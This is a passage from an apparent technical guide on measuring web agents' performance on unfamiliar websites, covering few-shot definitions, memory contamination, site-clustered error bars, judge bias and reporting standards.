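The automatic judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that came first, but this explains little of its lead over GPT-5.4. Human graders scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.6% and GPT-5.4 at 8.5%, both slightly higher than the judge did.

The Chinese article appeared in September 2026, but its 33% is the April result. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. But these programs are among the best-documented software in the world. Browser Use found that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 tasks in Browser Use's own test on live websites.

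### A paired test of famous and unfamiliar sites

The difference between the 98% on office software and the 38.5% on HandsOffBench doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the tasks have almost nothing in common. A better comparison would use the same task on a famous site and on an unfamiliar equivalent. The design below is a proposal.

Many hotels take bookings both on Booking and on their own sites, and many restaurants take orders both on DoorDash and on their own sites. The tester can ask an agent for the cheapest refundable room for two at one particular hotel on 12 March, once on each site. The hotel stays the same and the interface changes, so differences in what the agent knows about particular hotels should have little effect on the comparison. The tester should choose hotels whose own sites do not run on a well-known platform, or record the platform and report those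 pairs separately.

Some small hotels have badly designed websites, and an agent may fail there for reasons unrelated to exposure. People should therefore attempt the same tasks, so that their results can replace the untrained model's in the earlier correction. If A is the agent's success rate, H is the human one, and the subscripts f and u stand for famous and unfamiliar sites, the corrected gap is

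D = (A_f − A_u) − (H_f − H_u)

Suppose an agent completes 78% of tasks on the famous sites and 55% on the unfamiliar ones, while people complete 95% and 90%. The agent's gap is 23 points and the human gap is 5, so D = 23 − 5 = 18 points, which looks like a large advantage from familiarity.

As with the seen-unseen gap, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale, and more so here because people are already close to 100%. Measured in odds (successes divided by failures), the agent's drop from 78% to 55% is a factor of 2.9, and the human drop from 95% to 90% is a factor of 2.1. On that scale, harder websites could explain most of the agent's drop. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping only pairs on which people do about equally well and by using tasks hard enough that some people fail. ClawBench has one human run per task, which shows that the task is possible, but estimating a human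 success rate would require several people to try each task.

The human participants must also be new to both sites. Someone who has booked ten hotels on Booking has the same kind of advantage as the agent, so subtracting the human gap would remove part of the effect the test is meant to find. Participants could come from countries where the famous site has few users, if they read its language well.

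Human results can't correct for software that blocks automated visitors, because it rarely blocks people. The tester should record blocked attempts separately and drop any pair in which either site blocks the agent. Otherwise, blocking on a famous site could lower the agent's score there and make its performance on unfamiliar sites look better by comparison.

The paired design also helps compare two models whose training data are both secret. Suppose one model loses 23 points between the famous and unfamiliar sites and another loses 8 on the same pairs. The 15-point difference can't come from the unfamiliar sites being harder in general, since both models faced the same ones. The first model probably depends more on familiarity, unless the second scores so close to 100% on both kinds of site that the tasks are too easy to reveal its dependence.

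## How is few-shot performance on a new website measured?

An agent's few-shot performance on a new website is its success rate there after a stated amount of help, where each unit of help is called a "shot". For someone who uses the same booking site every week, this can matter more than the result of a first attempt, because an agent that fails at first may do well after a little help. Papers count different things as a shot, so their results are hard to compare unless each paper states its unit.

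### Four kinds of shot

A shot can be a demonstration on the test site or another site, an earlier task the agent attempted on the test site, or a period of free exploration before the task. For example, an agent starting its 51st task on an online shop may have notes from the previous 50 tasks and a stored map of 200 of the shop's pages, which a program made by clicking through them before the first task.

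| What the tester counts | Shots |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0 |
| Human demonstrations on this shop | 0 |
| Earlier tasks on this shop | 50 |
| Pages explored on this shop | 200 |

An agent that has already attempted 50 tasks is zero-shot if only demonstrations in the prompt count, and fifty-shot if earlier tasks count. If it stored notes only from the 20 tasks it completed, it could also be called twenty-shot, since it had 50 attempts to learn from but only 20 successes in memory. The number of attempts is the better main count because it reflects how much practice the agent used.

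### Demonstrations in the prompt

An early method automatically retrieved suitable demonstrations and copied them into the prompt. *SYNAPSE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stored whole trajectories from Mind2Web's training set, each labelled with its website, subject area and task. For a new task, the system retrieves the trajectories whose labels are closest in meaning to it and puts them before the instruction. If the test site is not in the store, the shots come from other websites.

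With GPT-3.5, the method's rate of correct steps on Mind2Web was 56% higher, in relative terms, than that of MindAct, an earlier prompting method. MindAct's prompt also contained worked examples, so this is not a gain over zero-shot performance. Zheng and colleagues added their changes one at a time. Shortening the pages raised the rate 32% above MindAct's, showing whole trajectories instead of multiple-choice questions increased the gain to 50%, and retrieval increased it to 56%. Retrieval therefore improved the rate by only about 4% (1.56/1.50 = 1.04).

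Verma and colleagues measured the effect of one demonstration more directly. For each of Mind2Web's ten new websites, they picked a task at random, put a person's trajectory for it in GPT-4o's prompt and tested the agent on the site's other tasks. For the two new domains, which contain 53 websites, they picked only one task per domain, so at least 51 of the sites had no demonstration of their own. The table shows the percentage of whole tasks the agent completed in this 2024 study.

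| Agent | New websites, before | New websites, after | New domains, before | New domains, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one demonstration in the prompt | 15.8 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| Same, with marks on the screenshots | 15.9 | 23.1 | 19.9 | 24.1 |
| CogAgent, weights updated on two demonstrations | 10.1 | 17.0 | 13.3 | 19.7 |

GPT-4o gained about 7 points from a demonstration on the same site and about 4 from one that was usually on a different site. Part of the benefit may therefore have little to do with the test site, since a demonstration also shows the model what a good sequence of actions looks like and how to write its answers. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets contain different websites.

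The agent's success rate on a sample of 30 tasks rose slightly and then levelled off as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 3, 5 and 10. Each task accounts for 3.3 percentage points in a sample that small, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Updating the weights

The third row of the table shows a different mechanism, in which the demonstrations change the model itself. Two demonstrations are very little training data for a model with 18 billion parameters, so Verma and colleagues first trained CogAgent to learn quickly from small amounts. This is called meta-learning. For each training website i, they started from the current weights θ and made a temporary copy trained on two tasks:

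θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the error on those two tasks, ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α is the step size. They then measured the copy's error L′ᵢ on two other tasks, one from the same website and one from a different website in the same domain, and used it to adjust the original weights:

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇L′ᵢ(θᵢ)

Here β is a second step size. Repeating this across 73 websites moves θ towards weights that improve noticeably after fine-tuning on two demonstrations. At test time, the team fine-tuned the model on two tasks from each new website, or from each new domain, and tested it on the remaining tasks.

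The "before" scores for CogAgent come from a copy that received ordinary fine-tuning on the same 292 training tasks and saw no demonstrations from the test sites. The gain of 6.9 points on new websites therefore combines the effects of meta-learning and the two shots. Neither version received extra demonstrations on the known websites, so the difference between their scores there is a rough estimate of the effect of meta-learning alone. The meta-learned model led by only 1.5 points on those sites, so most of the 6.9 points probably came from the demonstrations. Testing the meta-learned model on the new websites with no shots would have shown how much each contributed.

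### Workflows from earlier tasks

An agent can also learn from its own attempts, without human demonstrations. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a language model judged each attempt as soon as it ended. If the attempt appeared successful, the model extracted reusable routines, called workflows, and replaced specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". The prompt for later tasks on the same site then included these workflows. On WebArena's map, the agent first stored a workflow for finding a place by name and later built on it to create one for finding a place's zip code.

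With GPT-4, this agent completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. Agents without memory completed 23.5% when given both the raw HTML and the accessibility tree, and 15.0% when given only the tree. The workflow agent also used only the tree, so the closest zero-shot baseline is the 15.0% result, which it beat by 20.5 percentage points.

That gain may not carry over to newer models. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared workflow memory and two similar methods with a plain agent that had 15 steps per task instead of 10. On four WebArena sites with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The agent with workflow memory completed 39.3% and used about 99,000, since writing and reading the workflows uses tokens. The plain agent also had the highest average success with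 the other two models.

The comparison slightly favors the plain agent, because Hajimiri and colleagues also shortened its pages by removing duplicated text. On the forum site, the plain agent caught up with workflow memory only when it had 15 steps, so the workflows probably did help there when both agents had 10. Whether the shots were worth having depends on whether the zero-shot agent gets the same number of steps or the same number of tokens, so a tester should report both comparisons.

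### A map of the site

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) uses exploration instead of tasks or demonstrations. A program starts on a website's home page and clicks each distinct element once, exploring only one item in a list of similar products. It records where every click leads and which menus open, follows new pages up to a fixed depth, and has a language model summarise each page. At the start of a task, the agent can choose bookmarks from the resulting map, and it can see what is in a menu before opening it.

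On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed 58.8% of the 165 tasks with the map. The paper reports 51.2% without it, but the results for the five sites add up to 86 tasks, or 52.1%, so two digits may have been swapped. Using 52.1%, the gain is 6.7 points, or 11 tasks. With the map, the agent completed six more tasks on the shop and four more on GitLab. It completed the same number on the forum and one fewer on the map site, where nearly everything happens on a single screen.

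Hwang and colleagues list WebChallenger among "zero-shot" agents, meaning that nobody fine-tuned its model. But the agent had explored every benchmark website beforehand, including those in Online-Mind2Web, where it scored 51.0%. That score is useful to anyone who can let the agent explore a site in advance, but it isn't comparable with the score of an agent that opens the site for the first time.

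### When the shots contain the test

The shots can contain near-copies of the test tasks. Retrieval makes this more likely because it selects the most similar stored task. For example, an agent with one of Mind2Web's near-identical flight searches in its prompt has an almost complete script for the other. On MiniWoB++, a set of small practice pages, Zheng and colleagues' agent completed 99.2% of attempts across 64 kinds of task, but its demonstrations came from 48 of them. Only the other 16 tested whether the agent could apply a demonstration to a different kind of task.

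This matters more as the number of shots grows. Suppose a site has 300 tasks, four from each of 75 templates, and the tester picks the shots at random. With one shot, only three of the other 299 tasks (1%) share its template. With 50 shots, about 42% of the remaining tasks share a template with at least one shot. Success would then rise with the number of shots even if the agent had learned only to repeat scripts.

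Wang and colleagues checked for the effect of near-copies by drawing one task from each WebArena template, which left 197 tasks. Workflow memory still raised the success rate from 20.5% to 33.2%. That gain of 12.7 points is smaller than the 20.5-point gain on the full benchmark. Removing near-copies may explain the difference, but so could having fewer shots, because the agent had about 39 tasks per site to learn from instead of about 162.

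### Fifty tasks on one site

Memory that carries over between test tasks is also a form of exposure, as defined earlier. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks on one shop. An agent without memory has a 30% success rate throughout, while the success rate of an agent with memory rises as it learns the site.

| Tasks | Memory reset after each task (%) | Memory kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 30 | 30 |
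| 11 to 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 21 to 50 | 30 | 50 |
| All 50 | 30 | 44 |

The 44% combines the agent's success rate on a new shop (30%) with its rate once it knows the shop (50%), so it depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark. With 10 tasks on the shop, the same agent would score 30%, and with 200 it would score 48.5%. A tester who calls the 44% zero-shot overstates first-visit performance by 14 percentage points.

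Task order also affects the result. If the easy tasks come last, the agent seems to learn even when its memory is useless. Running the tasks in several random orders separates the effect of practice from the difficulty of the tasks. Wang and colleagues plot the average success over all tasks so far, which rises quickly over the first 40 or so tasks on the map site. This running average lags behind the current success rate. In the example above, it is 35% after 20 tasks, when the agent is already completing 40%.

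Resetting the memory avoids these problems. Before each task, Hwang and colleagues returned it to its state just after exploration, so every task had the same number of shots. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* describes a similar procedure, in which agents build their memory from training tasks, freeze it and then attempt separate test tasks. The paper also limits how much retrieved text and how many images an agent may receive. Freezing the memory still does not make the test zero-shot on the site. WebVoyager, one of the paper's benchmarks, covers only 15 websites, so the training and test tasks probably share most of them.

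### When the site changes after the shots

Learned skills can also go out of date. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 355 tasks on three self-hosted systems: GitLab, Magento (shop software) and WordPress (publishing software). Four kinds of agent learned skills on one version of each system, then attempted the same tasks after controlled changes to it. The skills ranged from written workflows to small programs that the agent could call.

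Chen and colleagues changed the websites in three ways. First, they moved to a much newer version of GitLab or Magento, or a different visual theme in WordPress, which put menus and pages in different places. Second, they altered the styling and underlying code of pages without changing what the pages could do. Third, they added a pop-up that covered the page and blocked every click until the agent closed it. The instructions and correct results stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four kinds of agent.

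| Where the agent was tested | No further change | Altered styling and code | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version on which it learned | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| New version or theme | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

The pop-up reduced success the most, by 24 points on the familiar version. The new version lowered it by 11 points and the altered styling by 5. This pop-up was a mild form that did not return once the agent closed it. In one Magento task, an agent noticed that something was wrong and stopped to ask whether it could continue, but it never closed the pop-up.

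Most of the pop-up's effect may have little to do with learned skills. One agent, which writes its skills as Python programs, called them only 0.29 times per task when the pop-up appeared on the familiar version, so at least 71% of its attempts used no skill. A pop-up would probably also stop an agent that had never learned anything. All four kinds of agent in the comparison learned skills, so the results show how much performance fell after a change but not how much of the benefit from the shots was lost. Testing an agent without skills under the same six conditions would provide the missing k = 0 score.

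Relearning the skills on the new version of Magento did not help. Agents with relearned skills completed 35.1% of tasks with altered styling and 14.9% with the pop-up, compared with 36.8% and 16.7% with the old skills, a difference of about two tasks in each case. Checking whether each proposed action could work on the current page raised success from 37.9% to 41.3% across all conditions, with the same stored skills. This suggests that an agent on a changing site needs to check its remembered steps against the page, even when its shots are recent.

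### A protocol for k shots

Given these problems, a tester can measure few-shot performance by first choosing the kind of shot and several numbers of shots, such as k = 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30. On each website, the tester then divides the task templates into a support group, which supplies the shots, and a test group. If the benchmark has no templates, the tester can group near-copies of tasks by their wording, as in the overlap audit.

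The tester uses the same test tasks for every value of k, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the tasks. The three shots at k = 3 include the one at k = 1. The tester repeats the procedure with several random draws of shots, because one demonstration may be much more useful than another. Verma and colleagues averaged five draws. After the agent learns from its k shots, the tester freezes its memory and restores it to that state after every test task.

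The k = 0 run needs the same harness, model and step limit as the others, with only the shots removed. A second zero-shot run can use the shots' token budget for extra steps, as in Hajimiri and colleagues' comparison. A further run with k demonstrations from a different website would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the test site.

Plotting success against k can change which agent looks better. The table gives invented results for two agents on the same test tasks.

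| Agent | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 43% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| B | 25% | 31% | 40% | 52% | 55% |

Agent A is the better choice for a site that a person visits once, and agent B is better for one that an office uses every day. A score at k = 0 or k = 30 alone would not show this. If the tester had used the same tasks as both shots and tests, B's steep curve might only show that it is better at copying.

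The cost of the shots belongs beside the curve. For human demonstrations the cost is mostly people's time, while for exploration and stored workflows it is mostly tokens. If learning costs F tokens once, each later task costs c tokens, and the agent completes a share s of N tasks, the average cost of a completed task is

(F/N + c) / s

Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks zero-shot, using 100,000 tokens per attempt, or 250,000 per completed task. After an exploration that uses 1.5 million tokens, it completes 50% at 110,000 tokens per attempt. Over 10 tasks, it uses 520,000 tokens per completed task including the exploration, about twice the zero-shot figure. The two figures are equal at 100 tasks, and beyond that the agent uses fewer tokens per completed task with exploration. If the site is redesigned before then, the agent may have to explore it again.

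## How many websites and runs does a reliable result need?

A benchmark would have given a different score on another set of websites. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of websites, so adding tasks on the same sites or repeating each task helps less than adding sites.

### Websites are the sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Error bars then show how much the score would probably change with another draw. For a claim about new websites, the random draw is of websites, as in the earlier formula for average success on websites outside the exposure set. A thousand tasks on one online shop would measure an agent's success on that shop almost exactly, but would give almost no information about its success on another shop.

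An agent's outcomes on tasks from the same website tend to be similar. An agent that can't use a hotel site's calendar fails every task there that involves a date, so ten such failures carry little more information than one. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between websites. It is 0 when the website makes no difference and 1 when every task on a given website has the same outcome.

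Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, because people interviewed in one neighbourhood resemble each other. Their correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks per website. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. The table shows this calculation for two benchmarks, assuming r = 0.1, a 50% success rate and the same number of tasks on each site. When the number of tasks varies between sites, the average is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026).

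| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 643 | 300 |
| Websites | 15 | 136 |
| Tasks per website | 42.9 | 2.2 |
| Design effect | 5.19 | 1.12 |
| Equivalent independent tasks | 124 | 268 |
| Standard error if the sites are ignored (points) | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Standard error with the correction (points) | 4.5 | 3.1 |

Online-Mind2Web has fewer than half as many tasks as WebVoyager but gives a more precise estimate of performance on new websites. Writing more tasks for WebVoyager's 15 sites would hardly help, because with r = 0.1, even an unlimited number would give only as much precision as 15/0.1 = 150 independent tasks.

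### How large is r in practice?

Published values of r for web agents are hard to find, but r can be estimated from the success rates that Wu and colleagues report for each of nine WebVoyager sites. An analysis of variance on their figures gives an r of about 0.09 for their own 7-billion-parameter agent, 0.10 for the open model UI-TARS, 0.13 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. A value of 0.1 is therefore plausible, though possibly low. Nine sites are too few to estimate r precisely, and all four agents completed less than 30% of the tasks.

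If r were 0.19, WebVoyager's tasks would provide only as much information as 72 independent tasks, and its standard error would be 5.9 points. Online-Mind2Web's standard error would barely change, at 3.2 points.

Operator, OpenAI's web agent, also performed very differently across sites. Akkil and colleagues tested it on their revised version of WebVoyager, with 35 tasks on most sites. It completed 68.6% of tasks overall, but 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking. If Operator had the same chance of success on every site, most sites' scores would fall between about 53% and 84%.

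The correlation can be much higher when tasks are variations of one another. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule and r averages 0.90, so the 45 questions together provide little more information than one. Tasks that share a template on a website, as many of WebArena's do, may be similarly correlated, so a tester should measure r instead of assuming a value.

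### Choosing the number of sites, tasks and runs

If r = 0.1 and the success rate is 50%, as before, the number of websites needed for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points depends on how many tasks each website has.

| Tasks per website | Websites needed | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 3 | 154 | 462 |
| 10 | 73 | 730 |
| 43 | 47 | 2,021 |

At least 39 websites are needed, however many tasks each one has. Using one task per site minimizes the total number of tasks, but finding and checking each website takes work, so two to five tasks on each of 100 to 200 sites is often a sensible compromise. Having several tasks per site also makes it possible to estimate r.

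Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a score also depends on the luck of each run. With W websites, m tasks per site and K runs per task, the standard error is

SE = √{ (1/W) · [ v_site + (v_task + v_run/K) / m ] }

where v_site is the variation between sites, v_task the variation between tasks on the same site, and v_run the variation between runs of the same task. Repeating tasks reduces only the last part. Miller gives an example with questions whose difficulty is evenly spread. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

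Running each task more times reduces the standard error less when a benchmark has few sites. In a pilot of *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workspaces and is unrelated to ClawBench, repeated runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. If web tasks have a similar correlation, five runs per task instead of one would lower the standard error from 4.5 to 4.3 points on WebVoyager's 15 sites, and from 3.1 to 2.4 points on Online-Mind2Web's 136 sites.

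Counting each run as a separate task makes a result look more certain than it is. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted 15 tasks five times. Uncertainty intervals calculated as if all the attempts were independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

Repeated runs matter more when a developer compares two versions of an agent on the same sites, because run-to-run luck can look like an improvement. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports two runs of an unchanged agent on a set of retail tasks, three days apart. The average score was the same both times, but the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 points. In a test like that, a three-point gain from one run of each version could easily be noise.

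### Resampling by site

The design effect is an approximation. A more direct way to get an interval is to resample whole websites, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw websites at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as it originally had.
2. Include all the tasks of each drawn site. A site drawn twice counts twice, and a site that was not drawn doesn't count.
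3. Calculate the score for this set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark in which models build websites, did this with 918 items based on 129 web pages. It used the same draw for every model, so every comparison between models covered the same pages. Some tests of agents use a similar method. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) groups 120 test items into 29 clusters by website and task, because items that share a site or screen aren't independent.

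The bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few websites. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. An interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. WebVoyager has 15 sites, so the t-based interval is safer there.

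The agent from Wu and colleagues averaged 27.4% over the nine sites, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if tasks are treated as independent and about 4.9 if the websites are treated as the sample. They describe their agent as the best on WebVoyager within 15 steps, but it leads the runner-up, UI-TARS, by only 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points across the nine sites. The data therefore don't show which agent would do better on other sites.

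A comparison can also lose its statistical significance when groups of tasks are resampled instead of individual tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents on visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.8 points on web tasks. Resampling individual tasks gave a confidence interval of 3.7 to 25.9 points, but resampling the nine task families widened it to −1.3 to 33.3, which includes zero.

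### What MiniWeb's interval covers

Pham-Dinh and colleagues report that their agent completed 58.1% of 62 tasks on MiniWeb's 13 held-out sites, with a standard error of 6.0 points, calculated by resampling the tasks 1,000 times. The 95% interval, about 46% to 70%, shows how much the score might change with 62 other tasks of the same kind on the same 13 sites, but not how much it might change with 13 other sites.

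With r = 0.1, the design effect for 4.8 tasks per site is 1.38, which would raise the standard error to about 7 points. The correction is small because MiniWeb has few tasks per site, but r is unknown here, and 13 sites are too few to estimate it well. Even a confidence interval computed by site would apply only to other sites built by the same coding agent.

The number of comparisons also matters. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that their executor scored 10.2 points higher when trained on single interactions instead of whole tasks, with a p-value of 0.027. After they corrected for making several comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.081, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

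*WebFactory* (2026) used a smaller sample, testing agents on 90 live tasks from three platforms. Training raised success from 20.4% to 53.4%, and the paper emphasises that the intervals, 13.0–30.0% and 43.0–63.5%, don't overlap. Those intervals treat the tasks as independent. With 30 tasks per platform and a correlation of r = 0.1 between tasks on the same platform, they would be about twice as wide and would overlap slightly. The 33-point gain is probably still real on those platforms, but three platforms are too few to predict the gain elsewhere.

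### Errors that look like a failure to generalise

Testing on more websites reduces random error but not errors that consistently lower scores on one group of sites. If such an error affects unseen sites more than seen ones, it looks like a failure to generalise.

Differences in blocking can produce a gap between an agent's scores on seen and unseen sites. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks on both groups whenever it can load the pages, but bot protection stops it on 5% of tasks on seen sites and 20% on unseen ones. It will score 57% on seen sites and 48% on unseen ones, a 9-point gap unrelated to what the agent learned.

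Ordinary faults can do the same when the seen sites are self-hosted and the unseen ones are live. Kara and colleagues put a program between the agent and the website to inject slow loading, server errors and late-loading scripts. Success rates fell substantially on all three benchmarks they tested, though a person would often respond to such faults by refreshing the page. Running the self-hosted sites with similar faults would make the two groups more comparable.

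Tasks also expire. Before building Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, then about two years old, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The new benchmark's 225 older tasks consist of 167 kept from Mind2Web, 24 that they rewrote and 34 from Mind2Web-Live. They also removed ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection, so its scores reflect performance on popular sites that mostly let agents in.

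An agent tested on an old list of tasks could fail many of them because they are impossible. *WebFactory* reduced this risk by having people check every live task in the 24 hours before the test. A page can still change between two agents' runs, so agents being compared should run at about the same time.

### Judges, step limits and harnesses

The choice of judge can change a score by more than many training methods do. Xue and colleagues had people grade six agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. People judged that Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, while the automatic judge gave it 71.8% when run on GPT-4o and 58.3% on OpenAI's o4-mini. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 74% of attempts with GPT-4o and 79% with o4-mini. Many of its errors were false passes based on made-up final answers.

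Let a be the chance that a judge passes a real success and b the chance that it passes a failure. If the true success rate is p, the reported rate is

ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, and the agent actually completes 60% of tasks on seen sites and 40% on unseen ones. The judge's scores will be 65% and 50%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 15 points. A judge that is equally lenient everywhere therefore understates a real gap. A judge that is more lenient on seen sites can produce a gap in the scores when there is no real one. For example, if the true rate is 50% on both groups and b is 0.20 on seen sites but 0.05 on unseen ones, the scores will be 57.5% and 50%.

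The judge's leniency could well differ between familiar and unfamiliar sites. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge agreed with people less often as Operator's attempts got longer, and attempts on unfamiliar sites may be longer because the agent has to search for things.

A comparison across benchmarks can also mix two kinds of grader. In a sample of WebArena attempts that Xue and colleagues reprint from earlier work, people passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts, while WebArena's own checking program passed 30.8%. Comparing the program's score with a model-graded Online-Mind2Web score would compare graders as well as websites. Having people grade a random sample from each group of sites gives estimates of a and b for that group.

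Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people and two models which of two web agents had done better on 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with the original human choices 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%, but the majority choice of a new group of people agreed with them only 63.2% of the time. Nearly all of the human disagreement was about when to call a tie.

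Step limits penalise unfamiliar sites if an agent needs extra steps to find its way around. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Operator used about 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. The benchmark's hard tasks take a person at least 11 steps, so at that rate an agent would need about 29 steps for the shortest of them. Wu and colleagues' 15-step limit would stop it about halfway. Testers should use the same harness and step limit on seen and unseen sites, and report how many attempts reached the limit on each.

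### The Emergence WebVoyager protocol

When research teams make these choices differently, their scores are not comparable. Akkil and colleagues compared the methods behind eleven published WebVoyager results. Teams reported the country where the agent ran for only three of them. They also reported a rule for CAPTCHAs for only three, and that rule was to count them as failures. For Browser Use's result, people rechecked attempts that the automatic judge had marked as failures or unknown, but not those it had marked as successes, so the rechecking could only raise the score.

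More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Some teams moved the dates forward without describing how, which matters because a date eight months ahead takes more clicks on a calendar than one next week. The company Skyvern made one task easier by changing the required rating for a cookie recipe from five stars to at least 4.5.

Their replacement, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks, with 35 on each of 14 sites and 45 that start from a search engine. Each task names the website the agent must use. A script sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead, so that selecting a date in a calendar is about equally hard in every run. Akkil and colleagues recommend running the agent from a US IP address and recording a video of each attempt.

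The protocol lets a person step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the task requires. Testers may repeat a failed attempt only if the cause was clearly external, such as an outage or a rate limit, and not if it was the agent's own reasoning, navigation or software bugs. Two researchers then grade every attempt against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

Operator scored 68.6% under this protocol, well below the 87% that OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. The difference doesn't show how much OpenAI's method inflated its score, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced some easy tasks with harder ones. Running Operator on the original tasks under the new rules would have separated the two effects.

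### What happens when testers drop sites

Testers often remove blocked sites, as Chae and colleagues did when they kept 220 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks. Wu and colleagues kept only 9 of WebVoyager's 15 sites. They dropped Amazon and Booking, among others, so their score covers neither general shopping nor hotel booking. Pham-Dinh and colleagues kept 536 WebVoyager tasks and 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

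Dropped sites may also be harder than the rest. In tests by Akkil and colleagues, Operator scored lowest on Booking, and removing that site would raise its overall score from 68.6% to about 71%. Browser Use reported 89% after removing 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of them were difficult but possible. If all 55 counted as failures, the score would be about 81%.

Excluding tasks also makes a comparison unfair when it is done for only some of the agents. Chae and colleagues list their agents' results on 220 tasks beside other agents' scores on all 300. Their percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks match only group sizes of 57, 85 and 43. These add up to 185 tasks, not 220, so it isn't clear which tasks each figure covers.

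Whether a blocked task should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to use the agent wants to know how often it gets the job done, so blocked tasks count as failures, while someone studying how agents learn to operate websites wants them left out. A tester can report both rates. The Qwen agent that Chae and colleagues trained completed 45 of 220 tasks (20.5%), which is 15% of the full 300 if the other 80 count as failures.

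Exclusions should not depend on the results. Before any scored run, the tester can check which sites load, then remove the same tasks for every agent and publish the removed tasks with a reason for each.

### What to report beside the score

A report on an agent's performance on new websites should state:

- the test websites, how the testers chose them, and the number of tasks on each
- every excluded site or task, the reason, and the score with the exclusions counted as failures
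- the number of runs per task and how the testers combined them
- the harness, including its version, page format, step limit and rules for retries
- the judge, including its model and prompt, and how often it agreed with people on seen and on unseen sites
- the dates of the runs and the country they ran from
- exposure to the test sites through each channel, marked present, absent or unknown
- a confidence interval from resampling websites, with the number of websites beside it
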